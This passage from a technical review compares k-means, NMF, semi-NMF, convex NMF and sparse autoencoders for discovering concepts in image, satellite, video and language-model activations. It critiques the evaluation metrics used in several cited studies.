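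K-means easily scores well on a test that removes a concept. Each of its codes has a single 1, so setting it to zero leaves only the average embedding, which has no information specific to the image. NMF spread its codes over many of the 500 concepts, so removing one changed little. A good dictionary of parts would also score badly on this test, because removing the concept for a beagle's ears would still leave the concepts for its fur and collar.

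Gordon and colleagues also moved a coefficient from one class's concept to another's and reported the gain in the second class's probability. For k-means, the reported average gain was −0.09 in the large version and −0.39 in the small one. These scores must measure something other than the gain they describe, because the average probability can't fall that far. They used about 75 classes, which leaves 74 possible targets per image. The probabilities of these targets add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 0.014 and can't fall by more than that.

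The study therefore gives good reason not to shift signed embeddings and run plain NMF on them. It is much weaker evidence about NMF on ReLU activations, which need no shift and on which Zhang and colleagues found NMF more faithful than k-means.

### Land-cover maps as an answer key

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested concepts against maps. Their data were embeddings of satellite images from two sources, AlphaEarth and Tessera, with one vector for every 10-metre pixel of land. AlphaEarth vectors have 64 numbers and Tessera vectors have 128. They sampled 210,000 square patches from around the world and used about 100,000 for training and another 100,000 for testing. The known concepts came from fourteen existing maps, and they sorted these concepts into 20 groups such as water, forest and cropland.

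They compared PCA, independent component analysis (ICA), NMF and sparse autoencoders, but not k-means. For NMF they subtracted each dimension's own minimum, so an extreme value in one dimension doesn't change the shift in the others, as it would with a single shift for all dimensions. They encoded new pixels by least squares, apparently without requiring the coefficients to be non-negative.

With 16 concepts per pixel, the methods explained the following shares of the variance in the test pixels:

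| | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 70% | 52% |
| ICA | 70% | 52% |
| NMF | 68% | 50% |
| Sparse autoencoder with random concept vectors | 78% | 53% |
| Best sparse autoencoder | 97% | 92% |

NMF came close to PCA, which suggests that its 16 vectors span nearly the same part of the space. The sparse autoencoder had a large lead, but it could use a different 16 of its 1,024 vectors for each pixel, whereas PCA and NMF had to use the same 16 everywhere. When Benson and colleagues used the 16 strongest of all 64 PCA components for each AlphaEarth pixel, the explained variance rose from 70% to 88%. Choosing concepts per pixel thus accounted for about two thirds of the autoencoder's lead over PCA on AlphaEarth.

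To compare concepts with the maps, they measured how well each concept's coefficient separates the pixels of a class from other pixels. The score is the probability that a random pixel of the class has a higher coefficient than a random pixel from elsewhere, with ties counting half. A coefficient unrelated to the class would score 0.5. A concept matched a group if it scored at least 0.65 or at most 0.35 for at least one class in the group. Low scores count because a coefficient that is low on water, for example, also identifies water.

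A typical single dimension of AlphaEarth matched 12 of the 20 groups, and a typical PCA component matched nine. By contrast, 88% of the concepts from one of the sparse autoencoders matched at most one group. This is weak evidence that the concepts separate the groups, because 80% matched none and only 8% matched exactly one. The autoencoder with random concept vectors also had 89% of its concepts match at most one group.

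Arithmetic explains this. Suppose a concept is either present or absent, and is present in a share p of the class's pixels and a share q of the others. The measure then equals

0.5 + (p − q) / 2

A concept reaches 0.65 only if it is at least 30 percentage points more common inside the class than outside it. If each pixel uses 16 of the 1,024 concepts, a concept is present in only 1.6% of pixels on average, so most concepts are too rare to match any class, whether or not they are meaningful.

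The same formula applies directly to k-means, whose codes contain only zeros and ones. Suppose forest covers 10% of the pixels and a cluster contains 1% of them. Even if the cluster lies entirely within the forest, it covers only a tenth of the forest and scores 0.55. With enough clusters, k-means would look perfectly specific on this test even if its centres were activations picked at random. Such random centres would be a useful baseline for comparing k-means with NMF, as random concept vectors were for the autoencoders.

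A rare concept may also be a poor detector. When Benson and colleagues picked the most specific match for each group, the autoencoder's concepts separated their groups less well than single dimensions did, with average scores of 0.75 and 0.84 respectively. Someone who wants to find all the forest in a new region would do better with the less specific dimension, provided it doesn't activate on too many other things.

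### One dictionary per class or one for all

ACE, ICE and CRAFT build a separate dictionary for each class, while Gordon and colleagues and Benson and colleagues built one for all their data. In the notation used so far, separate dictionaries solve

A₁ ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ and A₂ ≈ U₂V₂ᵀ

for two classes. A shared dictionary stacks the rows of A₁ and A₂ and uses the same V for both.

The choice matters most for concepts such as grass and fur, which appear in many classes. Suppose a dataset shows ten animals, each on ten backgrounds, and every activation mixes one animal with one background. The number of vectors needed for a full list of concepts depends on both the algorithm and the way the data are grouped:

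| | Separate dictionaries | Shared dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 10 dictionaries of 10 centres, 100 in total | 100 centres |
| NMF | 10 dictionaries of 11 vectors, 110 in total | 20 vectors |

With separate dictionaries, NMF can learn "cow" and ten backgrounds from the cow photographs, but it has to learn the backgrounds again from the sheep photographs, and the two grass vectors may not agree. A shared dictionary needs only one grass vector. Sharing doesn't help k-means in this example, because a cow on grass and a sheep on grass are different points, and none of the 100 centres represents grass alone. If a segmentation algorithm had cleanly separated the animals from the backgrounds first, k-means would need only 20 centres, so ACE's segments are even more useful when the dictionary is shared.

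Pooling classes can also let NMF separate things that always occur together within one class. If every cow in the dataset stands on grass, NMF can't separate the cow from the grass using the cow photographs alone. Adding photographs of empty lawns makes this possible because they show grass alone.

However, a shared dictionary may omit details of a single class. In a balanced dataset of 1,000 classes, a collar that only St Bernards wear can appear in at most 0.1% of the images. Giving the collar its own vector barely lowers the total error, and a vector for sky or grass lowers it more. A separate St Bernard dictionary would be more likely to include the collar. A compromise is to share a dictionary among related classes, as Mutahar and Miller did with up to 14 bird species.

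A shared dictionary can still contain concepts that aren't general. Benson and colleagues trained their autoencoder on global data, yet many of its concepts were regional. Of three concepts for woody vegetation, one had 80% of its 2,000 strongest patches in tropical rainforest climate, another had 91% in subarctic and continental climates, and the third was strongest in drier regions. These might be real types of vegetation, but dividing forest patches into random compact regions of the same size matched climate maps about as well. A concept for "forest in the north" is less reusable than one for "forest".

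Gordon and colleagues learned a dictionary of concepts from ImageNet, then searched MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, for the four images with the highest coefficient for a given concept. For "microwave", their method returned clear pictures of microwaves, while two of the rival methods returned pictures of whole kitchens. Microwaves usually stand in kitchens, so those methods' concepts had probably included the surroundings. The searches are only unscored illustrations, but a similar search would make a good test of k-means against NMF if one fixed both dictionaries, encoded images from a new dataset, and counted how many of the top images contain the labelled object.

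### When activations can be negative

The problems with shifting also matter for networks other than CLIP. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models and many recent image and video models, commonly use activation functions that can output negative values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that preprocessing such activations to suit NMF may distort their structure.

Suppose fur produces the activation (2, −1, 0), grass produces (−1, 2, 0), and a crop with both produces their sum, (1, 1, 0). Two concept vectors are enough to reproduce all three. Adding 1 to every number makes them non-negative, as NMF requires, and gives (3, 0, 1), (0, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 1). None of these is a weighted sum of the other two, so NMF now needs three vectors for two concepts. The shift also means that scaling a concept's vector no longer represents a different amount of that concept. Half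 as much fur gives (1, −0.5, 0), half the original fur activation, but the shift turns this into (2, 0.5, 1), which isn't a multiple of (3, 0, 1).

Ding, Li and Jordan proposed two variants of NMF that avoid the shift. **Semi-NMF** requires only the codes to be non-negative and lets the concept vectors contain any numbers. **Convex NMF** also has non-negative codes, but each concept vector must be a weighted average of the activations:

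V = AᵀG, with no negative entry in G and each column of G summing to 1

Each column of G holds the weights used to average the activations into one concept vector, so a concept vector can contain negative numbers if the activations do. In the fur and grass example, both variants can use (2, −1, 0) and (−1, 2, 0) to reproduce every activation exactly, including the one with half as much fur.

The variants fit between k-means and an unrestricted factorization:

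| Method | Code of one activation | Concept vectors |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | a single 1 | plain averages of the activations in each cluster |
| Convex NMF | non-negative amounts | weighted averages of activations |
| NMF | non-negative amounts | no negative entries |
| Semi-NMF | non-negative amounts | any numbers |

On non-negative data, a solution from any row of the table is also allowed in the rows below it, so for the same number of concepts, the lowest possible error never rises down the table. The same is true for data with negative values if plain NMF is left out.

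A lower error doesn't make semi-NMF the best choice, because its extra freedom can blur the concepts. With two concepts, plain NMF has only one exact answer for the five patches from the theory section, (4, 0), (2, 0), (0, 4), (0, 2) and (3, 3), which is an eye vector and a mouth vector. Semi-NMF can also reconstruct them exactly with (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1). The strong eye, (4, 0), is then 21.1 times the first vector plus 18.9 times the second, so a patch with only an eye appears to contain nearly equal amounts of two concepts. Semi-NMF needs an added constraint to rule this out, such as a penalty that favours sparse codes.

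Convex NMF's concept vectors are averages of activations, so they can't lie outside the cone that the activations form. In an exact fit, the activations can't lie outside the cone of the concept vectors either, so the two cones are identical. If the data include a pure example of every concept, and no concept vector is a weighted sum of the others, the edges of this cone are the concept vectors. Convex NMF then has only one exact solution, up to the order and length of the concept vectors. Unlike the proof for plain NMF, this argument doesn't require each concept to have a private neuron. It still requires pure examples, and it holds only approximately for real, noisy activations.

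The same constraint should make convex NMF more stable than semi-NMF. In the five-patch example, two semi-NMF runs could return eye vectors 42° apart, both with zero error, while convex NMF would return the same direction every time. Fel and colleagues found k-means more stable than plain NMF. Convex NMF may narrow that gap, since it and k-means both base their vectors on averages of the data.

The error after each restart can't be used to check whether restarts produce the same concepts, because very different dictionaries can have identical errors, as in the semi-NMF example. Benson and colleagues trained their autoencoders from three random starts and found that the share of explained variance changed by less than one percentage point. Checking whether the concepts also stayed the same requires comparing the concept vectors.

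### Concepts in four video networks

Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, used convex NMF because the four video transformers they studied produce negative activations. One, TCOW, tracks an object even while something hides it. Two were versions of VideoMAE, one trained to recognise actions and the other trained without labels. The fourth, InternVideo, was trained on videos and text.

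Their procedure resembles ACE with a time dimension:

1. Take 30 random videos and run them through the network.
2. At each attention head, a component that relates parts of the video to each other, divide each video into about 12 connected regions of similar activations. The regions extend through time, so they can follow a moving object.
3. Average the activations within each region to get one row of the activation matrix.
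4. Run convex NMF on the rows, choosing the number of concepts with silhouette scores.

The printed formula for convex NMF takes weighted averages of the channels instead of the regions. This is probably a mistake from swapping rows and columns, because Ding, Li and Jordan wrote each data point as a column.

Kowal and colleagues could check TCOW's concepts against the true outlines of objects because they ran it on computer-generated videos, for which every object's exact outline is known, even when the object is hidden. TCOW's task is to track objects behind and inside other things, so it should have concepts for the target, the objects that hide it and the containers that hold it. The table gives the intersection over union between the best-matching concept and the true outlines.

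| | Target | Hiding objects | Containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts from random crops | 3.0% | 31.5% | 43.3% |
| Concepts from regions of similar activations | 19.2% | 69.7% | 73.8% |
| TCOW's own output | 36.8% | 76.8% | 78.2% |

For containers, the best concept reached 94% of the score of the output from TCOW, which was trained on labelled outlines. Kowal and colleagues used outlines to choose the best match from the concepts of every head and layer, so a user without labels couldn't expect to find it as easily. They also compared only ways of dividing the video, with no k-means baseline. Their results agree with the image studies in which the choice between crops, positions and segments mattered about as much as the algorithm, or more.

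To find concepts that several networks share, one can't simply compare the vectors. The first number in a TCOW activation has nothing to do with the first number in a VideoMAE activation. Kowal and colleagues instead compared the regions that the concepts marked in the same videos. For four concepts, one from each network, they calculated

overlap = (area that all four concepts mark) / (area that at least one of them marks)

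The test used videos of two actions, rolling something across a flat surface and dropping something behind something. It included only the most important 15% of concepts in each network. A group of four concepts passed if the overlap was above 15% for the whole group and for every pair and every three concepts within it. Forty groups passed, with an average overlap of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% for all possible groups.

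An overlap of 17.1% is better than it sounds, because four regions of equal size would reach it if 45% of each was common to all four and the rest didn't overlap. But the contrast with 0.6% is less meaningful, because every group had to exceed 15% to be included, and with so many possible combinations, some would pass by chance. A stronger test would pair each network's concepts with the wrong videos and count how many groups still passed.

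Some matches may also be trivial. In early layers, the shared concepts mostly marked positions in the frame and in time. Any network that records where things are would have a concept for the top left corner, and these concepts would overlap across networks regardless of what the video showed. The matches in middle and later layers are more interesting, since concepts there followed objects and, except in TCOW, hands. Three of the networks had a concept for a container before something fell into it.

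Kowal and colleagues then used the concepts to outline moving objects in DAVIS, a set of labelled videos. They used the training videos to find the attention heads with the best object concepts, and extracted new concepts from those heads for the test videos. In each test video they picked the concept that best matched the object's outline in the first frame. The average intersection over union was 43–46% for the three networks they tested. Cleaning up the outlines with the Segment Anything Model raised it to 67–68%.

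The concept vectors for the new videos were new, so only the knowledge of where in the network to look carried over. Testing whether concept vectors can be reused would have required keeping the old dictionary and encoding the new videos with it. Convex NMF allows this, because finding the non-negative code for a fixed dictionary is the same problem that CRAFT solves for a new image.

### Semi-NMF in language models

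Researchers studying language models have mostly chosen semi-NMF over plain NMF, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In an early example from 2021, Yun and colleagues applied a method close to semi-NMF to BERT, a language model whose activations can be positive or negative.

Shafran and colleagues worked on the layers that process each word's activation separately, and found that semi-NMF vectors steered language models better than sparse autoencoders did. Steering is a demanding test because a concept vector has to produce the expected change in the output when added to an activation. A vector that only summarises which activations occur together might fail. But the survey notes that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited. The result also compares two methods with sparse or non-negative codes, so it doesn't show how k-means centres would have performed.

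Known concepts also provide a simpler test in language models. In benchmarks that the survey cites, PCA did worse than most other methods, including sparse autoencoders, at detecting known concepts and at steering. Classifiers trained on labelled examples detected the concepts better than sparse autoencoders. A classifier is therefore the better choice for someone who has labelled examples of the concept they want to find, while NMF and k-means are better suited to searching for concepts that nobody has labelled yet.
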